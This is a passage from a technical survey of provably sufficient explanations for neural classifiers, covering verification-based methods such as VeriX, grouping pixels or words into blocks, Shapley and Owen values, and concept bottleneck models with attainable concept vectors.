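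VeriX+ finds smaller explanations because it processes the pixels in a better order. It calculates how far the network's score for the predicted class could fall if a single pixel's value changed within its permitted range, and ranks the pixels by these bounds. On digits, the new order shortens explanations by less than 5%, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the original explanations were already close to the minimum size. On traffic signs, the original VeriX kept an average of at least 196 more pixels than necessary for the fully connected network.

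All six networks have only 20 ReLU neurons each. *VeriX* also reports on much larger ones, with 50,960 ReLU neurons for digits and 106,416 for traffic signs. For these, it uses an incomplete verifier, which calculates bounds on the output without searching through patterns and sometimes fails to prove a true statement. A pixel stays in the explanation whenever the proof fails, so the explanation is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. On the small digit classifier, using this verifier increases the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331. One explanation takes about 31 minutes for the large digit network and 2.4 hours for the large traffic-sign network, where each check takes 8.5 seconds. At that rate, explaining a 224 × 224 photograph, which has 50,176 pixels, would take about five days, and a network built for such photographs would probably make each check slower.

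*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation needed for the checks by verifying smaller, abstract versions of the network and refining them step by step. It reports finding much smaller explanations than earlier verification-based tools do, in much less time. The explanation shrinks during refinement, so a user can stop once it is small enough.

Methods without guarantees are faster. Anchors, which divides an image into segments and tests sets of segments by sampling, took 13 seconds per digit in *VeriX*'s comparison. But when the experimenters replaced everything outside the explanation with parts of 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations preserved the class every time. This test is stricter than VeriX's own guarantee, which covers only changes of up to ε.

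Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train the network to output an explanation along with its prediction. During training, a second pass keeps the selected features and changes the others. The network is penalized if its predicted class changes, and the penalty also grows with the number of features selected. This method works on large photographs and on text, and it avoids the search. However, training encourages the explanations to be sufficient but does not prove that the explanation for any particular input is.

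### Text and probabilistic guarantees

Work on guaranteed explanations for text predates *VeriX*. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), each released word may change only into one of its k closest neighbours in meaning, so the number of variants is finite but still large. Fifty words with ten neighbours each allow about 10^52 texts. According to *VeriX*, the 2021 paper points to existing work on hitting sets for computing its explanations, and its definition can weight features differently. *VeriX* argues that this approach would not scale to images, whose pixels vary continuously.

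Deleting features one at a time is less reliable under the probabilistic definition of sufficiency. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, so a set may contain a much smaller sufficient set even when no single feature can be removed from it. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, call a sufficient set locally minimal if no single feature can be removed. They accept such sets as approximations because ruling out all smaller sets would require checking every subset. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations contained no smaller sufficient set.

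The order of deletion affects how many features remain here too. In their example, a tree has three features and the required probability is 0.7. The third feature alone is enough, since keeping only it preserves the class with probability exactly 0.7. But if the procedure tests the third feature first, it drops that feature, because the other two give 0.75. Neither of those two is sufficient alone (0.6 and about 0.56), so the procedure ends with two features.

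### Minimum sets for tables

Exhaustive search can be slow even with few columns if the columns are real-valued and the classifier is a neural network. The number of candidate sets is manageable, but each one needs a call to a verifier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that deletion in the listed order takes 146 seconds on the HELOC data. With 23 columns, that is about 6.4 seconds per check, so checking all 8.4 million sets would take about 20 months.

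Finding a minimum set is much faster for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. Suppose the total score is 4.5 points above the approval threshold, and changes in four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. Releasing a set of features, or letting them vary, is safe if their possible losses add up to no more than 4.5. If we start with the smallest losses, we can release the 1-point and 2-point features and keep the other two. If deletion started with the 4-point feature, it could release nothing else and would keep three.

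Each loss is hard to compute because it is the minimum output of a small neural network, which takes a verifier to find. The algorithm narrows an interval for each loss until the intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to rank the features, and it can do this for all features in parallel. Releasing more features from the ranked list can only increase the total loss, so a binary search then finds the cut-off with about log₂ n checks of the whole network.

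| Data | Minimum set: size, time | Deletion, most harmless first: size, time | Deletion, listed order: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 4.0, 36 s | 16.3, 637 s | 16.6, 635 s |
| credit | 3.8, 133 s | 3.8, 408 s | 12.4, 474 s |
| HELOC | 5.6, 318 s | 9.5, 250 s | 15.6, 146 s |

On the breast-cancer data, deletion keeps about four times as many features as necessary. The new method is slower than deletion on HELOC, although it solves a harder problem there. As in VeriX, the guarantees cover only limited changes to the released features.

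Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also tried replacing each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the time to five to seven seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on HELOC were sufficient. The samples had missed low points in the functions.

### An exponential part that does not depend on n

For some neural networks, even Shapley values do not require time exponential in n. Marzouk and colleagues study binarized networks, in which all weights and neuron outputs are +1 or −1. A neuron in such a network outputs +1 if the number of inputs that agree with its weights reaches a threshold. If no layer has more than W neurons and no threshold is larger than R, they can compute exact SHAP values in time R^W times a polynomial in the number of features and layers. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in R and W together.

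The proof converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays with one array per feature. A simpler calculation for a fixed baseline shows where the saving comes from. It goes through the features one at a time, giving each either its present value or its baseline value. For every neuron in the first layer, it keeps a running count of agreements, which stops at R because higher counts make no difference. Two sets of features that lead to the same counts have the same effect on the rest of the network, so the calculation only has to record how many sets of each size lead to each combination of counts. With W = 4 and R = 5, there are at most 6^4 = 1,296 combinations, whether the input has twenty features or a thousand.

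The width and the thresholds both have to be small. If only the width W is bounded, the thresholds can be as large as the number of inputs n, and the factor grows to about n^W. For a black-and-white image of a digit with 784 pixels and a layer of ten neurons, that is about 9 × 10^28. Bounding the number of layers instead does not help, because the problem is already hard with a single hidden layer.

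The running counts can also be used to check whether a set of kept features is sufficient. Each kept feature has its present value, each released feature may take either value, and the set is sufficient if no reachable combination of counts leads to another class. Deletion then finds a minimal set with n checks. Finding a minimum set is also fixed-parameter tractable in R and W, because an algorithm can record the fewest kept features that produce each possible collection of reachable combinations. But 1,296 combinations can form up to 2^1,296 collections, more than the digit's 2^784 candidate sets.

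## Grouping pixels or words into blocks

The simplest way to reduce the number of features is to group them. A partition divides the n raw features into m blocks that don't overlap, such as square patches of an image, and an explanation may keep or release only whole blocks. Cutting a 28 × 28 image of a digit into a 4 × 4 grid gives sixteen blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and reduces the number of candidate sets from about 10^236 to 65,536. Whether a computer can then find a minimum set of blocks depends on what may replace a released block.

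### Any values, or one fixed replacement

If the pixels of a released block may take any values, each sufficiency check still ranges over every combination of those values. Suppose every pixel is black or white. Releasing one block leaves 2^49 possible images, which would take six and a half days to check at a billion evaluations a second. Releasing eight blocks leaves about 10^118 images. Using fewer, larger blocks does not help. With one block covering the whole image, the only candidates are the empty set and the full set. The empty set is sufficient only if the classifier gives every image the same class, which is coNP-hard to decide for a neural network. The problem is therefore hard even with one block (m = 1), so unless P equals NP, it is not in XP with m as the parameter.

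Grouping features into blocks helps when each check is quick. With a decision tree, finding a minimum set among the sixteen blocks takes at most 65,536 quick checks, however many pixels the blocks contain, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of blocks, m. With a network of h ReLU neurons, each check requires solving at most about 2^h linear programs, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in m and h together.

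The alternative is to give every released block fixed content, known as a baseline, such as a grey patch, a blurred copy of the same area or, in text, the mask token. Each candidate set then corresponds to one altered image. Checking every candidate for the digit takes 65,536 evaluations, or about a minute at a thousand per second.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* by Bassan, Eliav and Gur proves that, even without grouping, using a baseline lowers the complexity of finding a minimum set for a neural network from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete. The remaining difficulty is the search among candidate sets, which grouping shortens.

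### Where the two definitions disagree

An example image has two rows of two pixels, each black or white. A classifier returns "yes" when both top pixels are white and the two bottom pixels have the same colour. The input is all white, the blocks are the two rows, and the baseline is black.

| Rows kept | Class with the rest black | Sufficient for the black baseline? | Sufficient for all values? |
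|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| top | yes | yes | no |
| bottom | no | no | no |
| both | yes | yes | yes |

With the baseline, the top row alone explains the decision. But if one bottom pixel turns black and the other stays white, the class changes, so under the all-values definition the only sufficient set is the whole image. This mixed case never occurs with the baseline because both pixels of a row change together.

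Baseline sufficiency also differs from the strict definition in that adding blocks to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. If the four pixels are separate blocks, for example, keeping the two top pixels preserves the class, but keeping a bottom pixel as well changes it. To prevent this, one can require the class to stay the same whichever of the released blocks are replaced. This takes no further evaluations, because the same 2^m masked images cover all the combinations. The marking procedure for yes/no features applies unchanged.

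*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a baseline definition for photographs, with superpixels (regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) as the units. A set of superpixels qualifies if the network's score for the class stays above 90% of the original when everything else is blurred, and if no smaller set inside it also passes this test. The method collects as many qualifying sets per image as it can using beam search, which extends only the most promising partial sets.

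The choice of baseline also affects which sets are sufficient. In the four-pixel example, a white baseline reproduces the input, so even the empty set is sufficient. *LCE* (2024), which presents a method for explaining ultrasound classifiers, describes a classifier that labels an entirely black image "benign" with 96% probability, because black patches resemble benign tumours. Masking with black could therefore make the empty set look like a complete explanation for any scan classified as benign.

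Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested how much the choice of replacement values matters by replacing the released pixels in explanations that Anchors produced for handwritten digits. The predicted class stayed the same in 97.5% of cases when an adversarial search changed each released pixel by at most 0.12, and in 91.1% when the new values were random. It stayed the same in only 16.1% when all the released pixels were set to zero, which is black in these images. A set that is sufficient under small changes may not be sufficient under a baseline, because the baseline can be far from the original values. All-values sufficiency implies sufficiency under both small changes and a baseline.

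The size of an explanation also depends on what replaces the omitted features. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained networks to output their own explanations, the digit network kept 1.4% of the pixels if the training used small adversarial changes and 23.7% if it used the zero baseline. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports masks that keep only 1–2% of a digit's pixels while preserving the class and the network's confidence, whereas the abductive explanations it compares them with cover large parts of the digit. It presents the smaller sets as more faithful, but a difference in size is to be expected because the masks are optimized to preserve the output for masked images, while an abductive explanation has to hold for every permitted change.

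### From blocks back to pixels

Under the all-values definition, the pixels in a sufficient set of blocks form a sufficient set of pixels. Bassan and Katz (2022) prove this in *Towards Formal XAI*, where they call the blocks bundles. Let U be the set of all pixels in the kept blocks. The blocks are sufficient if every image that agrees with the input on U has the same class as the input, which is exactly the condition for U to be a sufficient set of pixels.

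A block explanation may still be much larger than necessary. Suppose the minimum sufficient set has k pixels and no block has more than b pixels. Under the strict definition, a sufficient set stays sufficient when pixels are added, so it is enough to keep every block that contains one of the k pixels. This gives at most k blocks and b × k pixels. An explanation can reach this bound. If a classifier returns "yes" only when sixteen particular pixels are white, one in each block of the digit image, then an all-white image has a minimum explanation of 16 pixels, but the only sufficient set of blocks is the whole image, with 784 pixels. If all sixteen pixels lie in one block, the block explanation has 49 pixels.

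Bassan and Katz compared individual pixels with bundles of pixels, called superpixels, on the 100 digits and 100 images of clothing about which their networks were least confident. Each network had 40 hidden neurons. The method deleted bundles one at a time, and a verifier checked each step. Released pixels could take any value.

| | Single pixels | Bundles |
|---|---|---|
| digits: finished within an hour | 16% | 100% |
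| digits: average time | 3,264 s | 115 s |
| digits: size relative to the minimum, at most | 1.61 | 5.13 |
| clothing: finished within an hour | 100% | 100% |
| clothing: average time | 141 s | 120 s |
| clothing: size relative to the minimum, at most | 1.23 | 1.62 |

The size ratios are upper limits because the exact minimum is unknown. Bassan and Katz calculate a lower bound on it using the hitting set duality, with only contrastive sets of one or two pixels. For bundles, they cautiously assume that each bundle that can change the class contributes just one pixel to the minimum, so 5.13 may overstate the real excess. Bundles gave a large speed-up on digits but cut the running time by only 15% on clothing, where the pixel method already finished every time.

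Some methods use groups only to speed up computation. *FAME* (2026) releases pixels in batches and chooses each batch by solving a knapsack problem (selecting items under a limit on their total weight). Its explanations are still sets of individual features.

### The partition is part of the explanation

Suppose the four-pixel classifier returns "yes" exactly when both top pixels are white. If the blocks are rows, the minimum explanation of an all-white image is the top row. If the blocks are columns, the only explanation is the whole image, because each column contains a top pixel. Both explanations are correct, but the second doesn't show that the bottom row is irrelevant.

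Practical tools have the same problem. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides an image into superpixels and masks random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model to predict the classifier's output based on which superpixels are visible, and gives more weight to images with few masked superpixels. The model's coefficient for each superpixel is used as its importance. Anchors, which the same researchers published in 2018, depends on a partition in the same way.

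In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) changed only the partition, keeping the classifier and LIME's other settings fixed. Their network sorts scanned documents into 16 types, and they explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. The partitions included text boxes from character-recognition software and superpixels from Quickshift and SLIC, two standard algorithms that group pixels by colour and position.

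| Blocks | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| text boxes and one background block | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

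Agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same image. Insertion restores the blocks in order of importance and averages the classifier's score over the steps, so a higher average is better. Deletion averages the score while removing the blocks in the same order, so a lower average is better.

Partitions with fewer blocks give more stable results because LIME has fewer coefficients to estimate from its random samples. With sixteen blocks, there are only 65,536 possible masked images, and evaluating all of them would remove the disagreement between runs. Telnoff and colleagues used up to 8,000 per explanation. Stable explanations can still be inaccurate, and even with text boxes, the linear model accounts for little more than half of the variation in the classifier's output. Adding the background outside the text boxes as a single extra block lowers the insertion score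 from 0.764 to 0.179.

The partition can also determine whether a user notices a fault in the classifier. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. Of the 60 images Telnoff and colleagues examined, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Because the 15 documents were selected by the text-box result, the comparison doesn't show how often SLIC finds a code that the text boxes miss.

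For photographs, superpixels do better than a grid. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of partition, sampling method and importance formula on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They measured the average class score when removing the least important pixels first, minus the average when removing the most important first. With a 7 × 7 grid, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two similar methods scored between 14.6% and 15.8%. With about 49 SLIC superpixels, they scored between 17.1% and 18.0%. Changing the partition thus made more difference than changing the formula, although papers on new methods usually emphasize the formula. Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows whether explanations that score higher on this measure are more useful to people.

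Forty-nine blocks are already too many for exhaustive search with a large network, because they have 5.6 × 10^14 combinations. A 224 × 224 photograph divided into patches of 16 × 16 pixels has 196 blocks and about 10^59 combinations. Dividing the same photograph into only 16 equal square blocks would make each block 56 pixels wide, and many objects would share a block with their surroundings.

### Shapley values over segments

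Shapley values with a baseline use the same masked images, so exact values for sixteen blocks also take 65,536 evaluations. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) divides each image into more than a hundred segments, too many to compute exact values. It estimates the values by sampling combinations of each segment's neighbours, which are the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept.

Another solution is to group the blocks. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value, averages only over orders in which the members of each group switch consecutively. If the sixteen blocks form four quadrants of four, at most one quadrant is partly switched at a time, and only 464 of the 65,536 combinations occur. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives the example of 50 features in a three-level hierarchy, for which 4,096 evaluations are enough.

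Grouping features changes the explanation as well as the computation it requires. In the loan example, the Shapley values were 7/12 for the record and 3/12 for the income. If the job and the guarantor form a group, the record's share rises to 8/12 and the income's falls to 2/12, although the classifier and the applicant are the same.

In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) refine the blocks during the calculation instead of fixing them in advance. They criticize LIME because it cannot correct a poor initial partition, and such a partition spoils the explanation. ShapBPT first builds a tree by repeatedly merging neighbouring regions, preferring pairs with similar colours and a small combined area and perimeter. It then works down from the whole image, always splitting the region with the largest total value next.

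Calculating values for a balanced tree of depth d takes on the order of 4^d evaluations, roughly the square of the number of end regions, 2^d. Sixteen regions need a few hundred evaluations, but splitting a 224 × 224 photograph into single pixels would need about 2.5 billion. Rashid and colleagues therefore stop after 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations. They report that their tree locates objects with fewer evaluations than one that halves rectangles, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred its explanations.

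### Words and sentences

Text already divides into natural blocks, such as words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained two versions of a network that classifies film reviews and outputs its own explanations as sets of words. When mask tokens replaced the words outside the explanation, the explanations contained 29% of the text on average. When random words replaced them, the figure was 50%, probably because random words can push the class in the other direction, while masks mostly remove information. Neither version comes with a proof that its explanations preserve the class, but in tests they did so for 98% of reviews with masks and 96% with random words.

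Grouping tokens into sentences greatly reduces the number of blocks. If a 200-token paragraph has ten sentences, there are only 1,024 ways to mask them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) argues that sentences are also better units for readers, because a sentence expresses a complete thought and a token on its own is ambiguous. Its method finds the sentences of a prompt that most influenced a chosen part of a language model's response. It trains one network to score how well prompts and responses match, then uses those scores to train a second network to select the influential sentences. The second network does this in a single pass, so explaining a response takes no queries to the language model. However, the selection is a learned estimate, which Rezaee and colleagues describe as observational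 rather than causal.

Other methods score tokens first and group them afterwards. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) splits text at line breaks and sentence boundaries, then averages the token scores for each pair of sentences. It notes that methods based on deletion can remove whole sentences directly. The two approaches may give different scores. Suppose a review contains the sentence "The plot was dull and the acting awful", and either "dull" or "awful" is enough for a negative classification. Deleting one word at a time doesn't change the class, so every word scores zero and so does the sentence, but deleting the whole sentence may change the class.

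### A location without a name

Several researchers object to pixel explanations because of what pixels mean to a reader, regardless of how many there are. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for the person receiving the explanation. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that low-level features such as pixels often lack conceptual meaning.

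Grouping pixels into blocks addresses part of this objection. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) offers superpixels as units because selecting individual pixels can leave highly fragmented regions, and a connected region is easier to look at. But a region still has only a location and a shape. Suppose the explanation of a digit classified as "9" consists of the two upper middle blocks. The reader interprets them as a loop, but the calculation establishes only that those 98 pixels fix the class. The classifier might depend on the loop, the thickness of the stroke or the gap inside the loop, and keeping the blocks preserves all three.

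The lack of names also makes explanations hard to combine. The same block may hold part of a loop in one image and empty background in the next, so counting how often each block appears in a thousand explanations shows where the classifier's evidence tends to be but not what it is. Superpixels do not even have fixed positions, because the algorithm redraws them for every image. Text boxes and sentences are easier to interpret because their content is in words. Telnoff and colleagues could recognize the shortcut in their document classifier because the most important box contained an identification code.

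## Human concepts as the features

Like grouping pixels into blocks, describing an input by a short list of concepts such as "feathers" and "beak" makes the number of features small, but concepts also have names. This requires a classifier with two parts, f(x) = h(g(x)). The concept map g turns the raw input x into m yes/no concept values, and the head h computes the class from those values alone. Explanations can then be sets of concepts, and the number of features is m instead of n. Some networks are designed with this form. In others, researchers have to locate the concepts after training, and the decomposition holds only approximately.

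### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a network with the two parts built in. In the usual design, g is a large neural network and h is a simple model, typically a linear layer with few nonzero weights (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*). The training data include the correct value of every concept as well as the correct class.

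*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) uses melanoma as an example. The model g detects signs such as dots or streaks on the skin, and h predicts melanoma from those signs. If g detects streaks but a doctor sees none in the image, the doctor can overwrite that value and have h recompute the prediction. The same design works with language models. The language model answers a fixed list of questions about an input, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

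Skirzyński and colleagues also list the ten data sets that appear most often in 123 papers on these models. The last column below gives the number of possible concept vectors, 2^m.

| Task | Concepts (m) | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| restaurant reviews | 4 | 16 |
| melanoma (two data sets) | 7 | 128 |
| osteoarthritis | 10 | 1,024 |
| chest X-rays | 14 | 16,384 |
| faces | 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
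| material textures | 47 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| skin lesions | 48 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| animal species | 85 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| bird species | 312 | 8.3 × 10^93 |

Most of the medical vocabularies are small enough to search exhaustively, but the bird data, which 72 of the 123 papers use, have far too many concepts.

Someone has to label every concept in every training example, so the work grows with m. To avoid this work, some models get the labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. Debole and colleagues found that these labels can differ considerably from those of experts, and that the resulting models often predict the right class from poor concepts. An explanation that includes "necktie" therefore guarantees something about the necktie detector's output, whether or not the photograph shows a necktie. Leakage, which is information that a predicted value carries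 beyond the concept's true value, can widen the gap between the detector's output and the true concept.

### Explaining the head

A set S of concepts is sufficient over all vectors if h returns the same class for all of the 2^m concept vectors that agree with g(x) on S. To find a minimum set, we evaluate g once on the input x and then run the table algorithm for yes/no features on h. If one evaluation of h takes time T, the running time is one evaluation of g plus 2^m × (T + m). The number of raw features, n, affects only the evaluation of g, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in m for any g and h that run in polynomial time. A chest X-ray with 14 concepts takes 16,384 evaluations of h at any image resolution.

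For many concept bottleneck models, even this search is unnecessary. If h is linear and there are two classes, ranking the concepts by how strongly they support the decision gives a minimum set in polynomial time, as Barceló and colleagues showed for linear classifiers in general. With more classes, a single ranking may not work, because the concepts that best separate a sparrow from a finch may differ from those that best separate it from a gull. The number of concepts then matters again, although each check is still quick.

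The table algorithm also needs binary concept values. Debole and colleagues note that g typically outputs real numbers, so a designer has to round them before they reach h. A linear head doesn't need this rounding if each value has a known range. The difference between two class scores is then smallest when every released concept is at one end of its range, so one calculation per rival class is enough to check a set.

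### Vectors that no input produces

Suppose h returns "bird" when an input has both feathers and a beak, and "not a bird" otherwise. Every feathered input has a beak, but a turtle has a beak and no feathers. The input to explain has both.

| Feathers | Beak | Class | Does any input produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | bird | yes |
| yes | no | not a bird | no |
| no | yes | not a bird | yes |
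| no | no | not a bird | yes |

Over all four concept vectors, only the full set {feathers, beak} is sufficient, because an input with feathers but no beak would be classified differently. However, no such input exists. A concept vector is attainable if g produces it for some input. Over the three attainable vectors, {feathers} alone is sufficient.

A set of concepts that is sufficient over all vectors is also sufficient over the attainable ones. Let S be sufficient over all 2^m vectors for an input x, and let v be any attainable vector that agrees with g(x) on S. Since S is sufficient over all vectors, h(v) = h(g(x)). So S is sufficient over the attainable vectors, which means the whole classifier assigns the same class to x and to every input whose concept values match those of x on S.

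Explaining h over all vectors therefore gives a valid guarantee about f without searching through raw inputs. The explanation may be longer than necessary, because the converse fails in the bird example.

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark that shows the difference on a larger scale. Its inputs are images of completed Sudoku boards, and each of its 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once. The head returns "valid" if all 27 are true. If every concept vector is allowed, an explanation of a valid board needs all 27 concepts, but 21 are enough for real boards. When the three blocks in a band of three rows are correct, each digit occurs three times in the band, so two correct rows force the third to be correct. One row in each of the three bands is therefore redundant, and by the same argument, so is one column in each of the three stacks.

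This shorter explanation depends on g making no mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that if each concept is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the model mislabels a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 1% and m = 27, that is 24%. If g wrongly outputs "no" for one row, it produces a vector that no real board has, and the six concepts are no longer redundant. A user who overwrites concept values can also give h a vector that g never produces. The guarantee over all vectors is safer for models that people are meant to correct.

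### Constraints known in advance

Sometimes an expert can write down which combinations of feature values are impossible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier with such a constraint as a partial function, undefined on impossible inputs. They prove that every minimal sufficient set found without the constraint contains a minimal sufficient set for the constrained problem. The second set can be much smaller. For example, if feature 1 can be "yes" only when all the others are, an explanation that lists all n features as "yes" shrinks to feature 1.

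In one example, a company shortlists graduates for interview based on four courses: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. For a student who took all four, the classifier's minimal sufficient sets are {logic, knowledge representation} and {knowledge representation, probability}. But university rules require every student to take logic or probability. They also make probability a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, and require logic or artificial intelligence for knowledge representation. Under these rules, {knowledge representation} is sufficient on its own, since every permitted combination of courses that includes it leads to an interview.

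Gorji and Rubin reduce the constrained problem to the ordinary one by replacing the classifier with the formula "constraint implies decision", which is true on every impossible input. The table algorithm changes only in step 1, where it now leaves a set of flips unmarked if the resulting vector violates the constraint. In the bird example, flipping the beak alone changes the class but gives an impossible vector, so that flip stays unmarked and {feathers} counts as sufficient. Gorji and Rubin also show that counting impossible inputs as refusals instead produces the least concise explanations of a positive decision.

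The problem remains fixed-parameter tractable in m if the constraint can be written as a formula that is quick to evaluate. Such constraints are common. Twelve yes/no features for the months of the year have 4,096 combinations, but only 12 are possible, and vocabularies with mutually exclusive colours or shapes are constrained in the same way. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies the complexity and formal properties of explanations under such constraints.

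### Is a given vector attainable?

Without a stated constraint on which combinations of concept values are attainable, an algorithm can find this out only from g, so the number of raw features n matters again. To determine whether some input has feathers and no beak, the algorithm has to search the raw inputs for one on which g gives those two values, and with n yes/no features there are 2^n raw inputs. This is hard in general even with one concept. If g returns "yes" exactly when the input satisfies a given logical formula, then deciding whether "yes" is attainable is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

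Finding a minimum set over attainable vectors is hard for the same reason, even with m = 1. If the head returns the concept's value, the problem is the same as for a single block that covers the whole image. It is therefore not in XP with m as the parameter, unless P equals NP.

A data set can sometimes be enough to find a minimum sufficient set over the attainable concept vectors without a search. Every concept vector in the data is attainable, although a missing vector may just be rare. A set that is sufficient over all vectors is also sufficient over the attainable ones, and therefore over those in the data. The minimum size over attainable vectors is therefore at most the minimum over all vectors and at least the minimum over those in the data. Both bounds take about 2^m steps to compute once g has processed the data. If they are equal, a minimum set over all vectors is also a minimum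 set over the attainable ones.

For photographs, we also have to decide what counts as an input. An array of pixels that looks like noise might make g output feathers and no beak. To exclude it, we need a test for realistic images, such as an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study classifiers paired with such a detector and prove that the expressiveness of the input distribution can greatly affect how hard the classifier is to explain.

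Even a decision tree with one question can become hard to explain in this way. Suppose the tree returns the value of one feature, which is "yes" for the input to explain. The detector accepts every input with "yes" on this feature, but accepts an input with "no" only if its other features satisfy a given formula. The empty set is then sufficient exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so all the difficulty comes from the detector.

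### Concepts in an existing network

Most image classifiers have no concept bottleneck. Their encoder turns the image into an embedding of a few hundred or thousand real numbers, which are not concept values, and their head computes the class from the embedding. Canizales and colleagues start from the hypothesis that networks represent a concept as a direction in the space of embeddings. The more closely an embedding points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

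To find the directions, they use CLIP, a vision-language model that embeds images and captions in the same space. They insert a word such as "harbour" into dozens of caption templates ("a photo of a ...", "a sketch of the ...") and average the captions' embeddings, which requires no labelled images. To explain another network, they fit a linear map from its embeddings to CLIP's and a separate map back.

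The maps lose information. In one test, mapping embeddings to CLIP's space and back lowered the measured strength of the concept "horns" from 0.77 to 0.65 for the network ResNet18, and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19. The map has to compress the 4,096 numbers in each VGG19 embedding into CLIP's 512.

Releasing a concept means erasing it from the embedding. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods.

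- Ortho, which they introduce, moves the embedding as little as possible while bringing its score on each erased concept to zero and preserving its scores on the others. A score here is the dot product with the concept's direction.
- SPLiCE rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors and removes the terms for the erased concepts. The rewriting alone can change the predicted class, so they do not use it for VGG19.
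- LEACE applies a linear transformation, fitted to training data, after which no linear classifier can detect the erased concept.

When two concept directions overlap, erasing one concept can change the other's score. For example, the embedding (1, 1) scores 1 on the concept direction (1, 0) and 1.4 on (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of the embedding along the first direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the second score to 0.8. Ortho instead gives (0, 1.75), which reduces the first score to 0 and keeps the second at 1.4, but does so by raising the second coordinate above its original value of 1.

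For an image x, hₓ(b) is the class that the head returns after the method erases every concept that the vector b sets to 0. A set S of concepts is sufficient if hₓ returns the original class for every b that keeps the concepts in S. The guarantee therefore covers hₓ, a function of m yes/no values that researchers construct separately for each image and that is not part of the network.

### The monotonicity assumption

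If a set S contains ten of 300 concepts, each of the other 290 may be present or erased, so fully checking whether S is sufficient would take 2^290 passes through the head. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that if the head returns the original class for some erased embedding, restoring another concept does not change that class. One pass with all the concepts outside S erased is then enough. If it returns the original class, so does every other permitted combination, because each can be reached by restoring concepts one at a time. Without the assumption, this pass checks only whether S is sufficient when the other concepts are replaced in one fixed way, as when image blocks are replaced with a grey patch.

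Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on eight groups of images. For each group, they took the 50 most widely applicable sufficient sets and five images per set, then restored ten random concepts one after another. The images kept their original class in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, and in 78% on average. The researchers interpret this as probabilistic support for the assumption. They add that their test concentrates on heavily erased embeddings, where failures are most likely.

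Under the strict definition, however, a single failure shows that a set is not sufficient. In the worst group, 47.5% of the cases failed, so at least 47.5% of the pairs of set and image must have failed one or more times. Many of the reported sets are therefore sufficient only in the weaker sense of the single pass.

Minimal contrastive sets don't depend on the assumption. As with flips of yes/no features, erasing a whole minimal contrastive set at once must change the class. Canizales and colleagues prove this and conclude that their algorithms are correct for contrastive sets. That is right for a search that tests all smaller sets first, but an algorithm that drops one concept at a time may still miss a much smaller contrastive set if the head is not monotone.

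### Searching a vocabulary of hundreds of words

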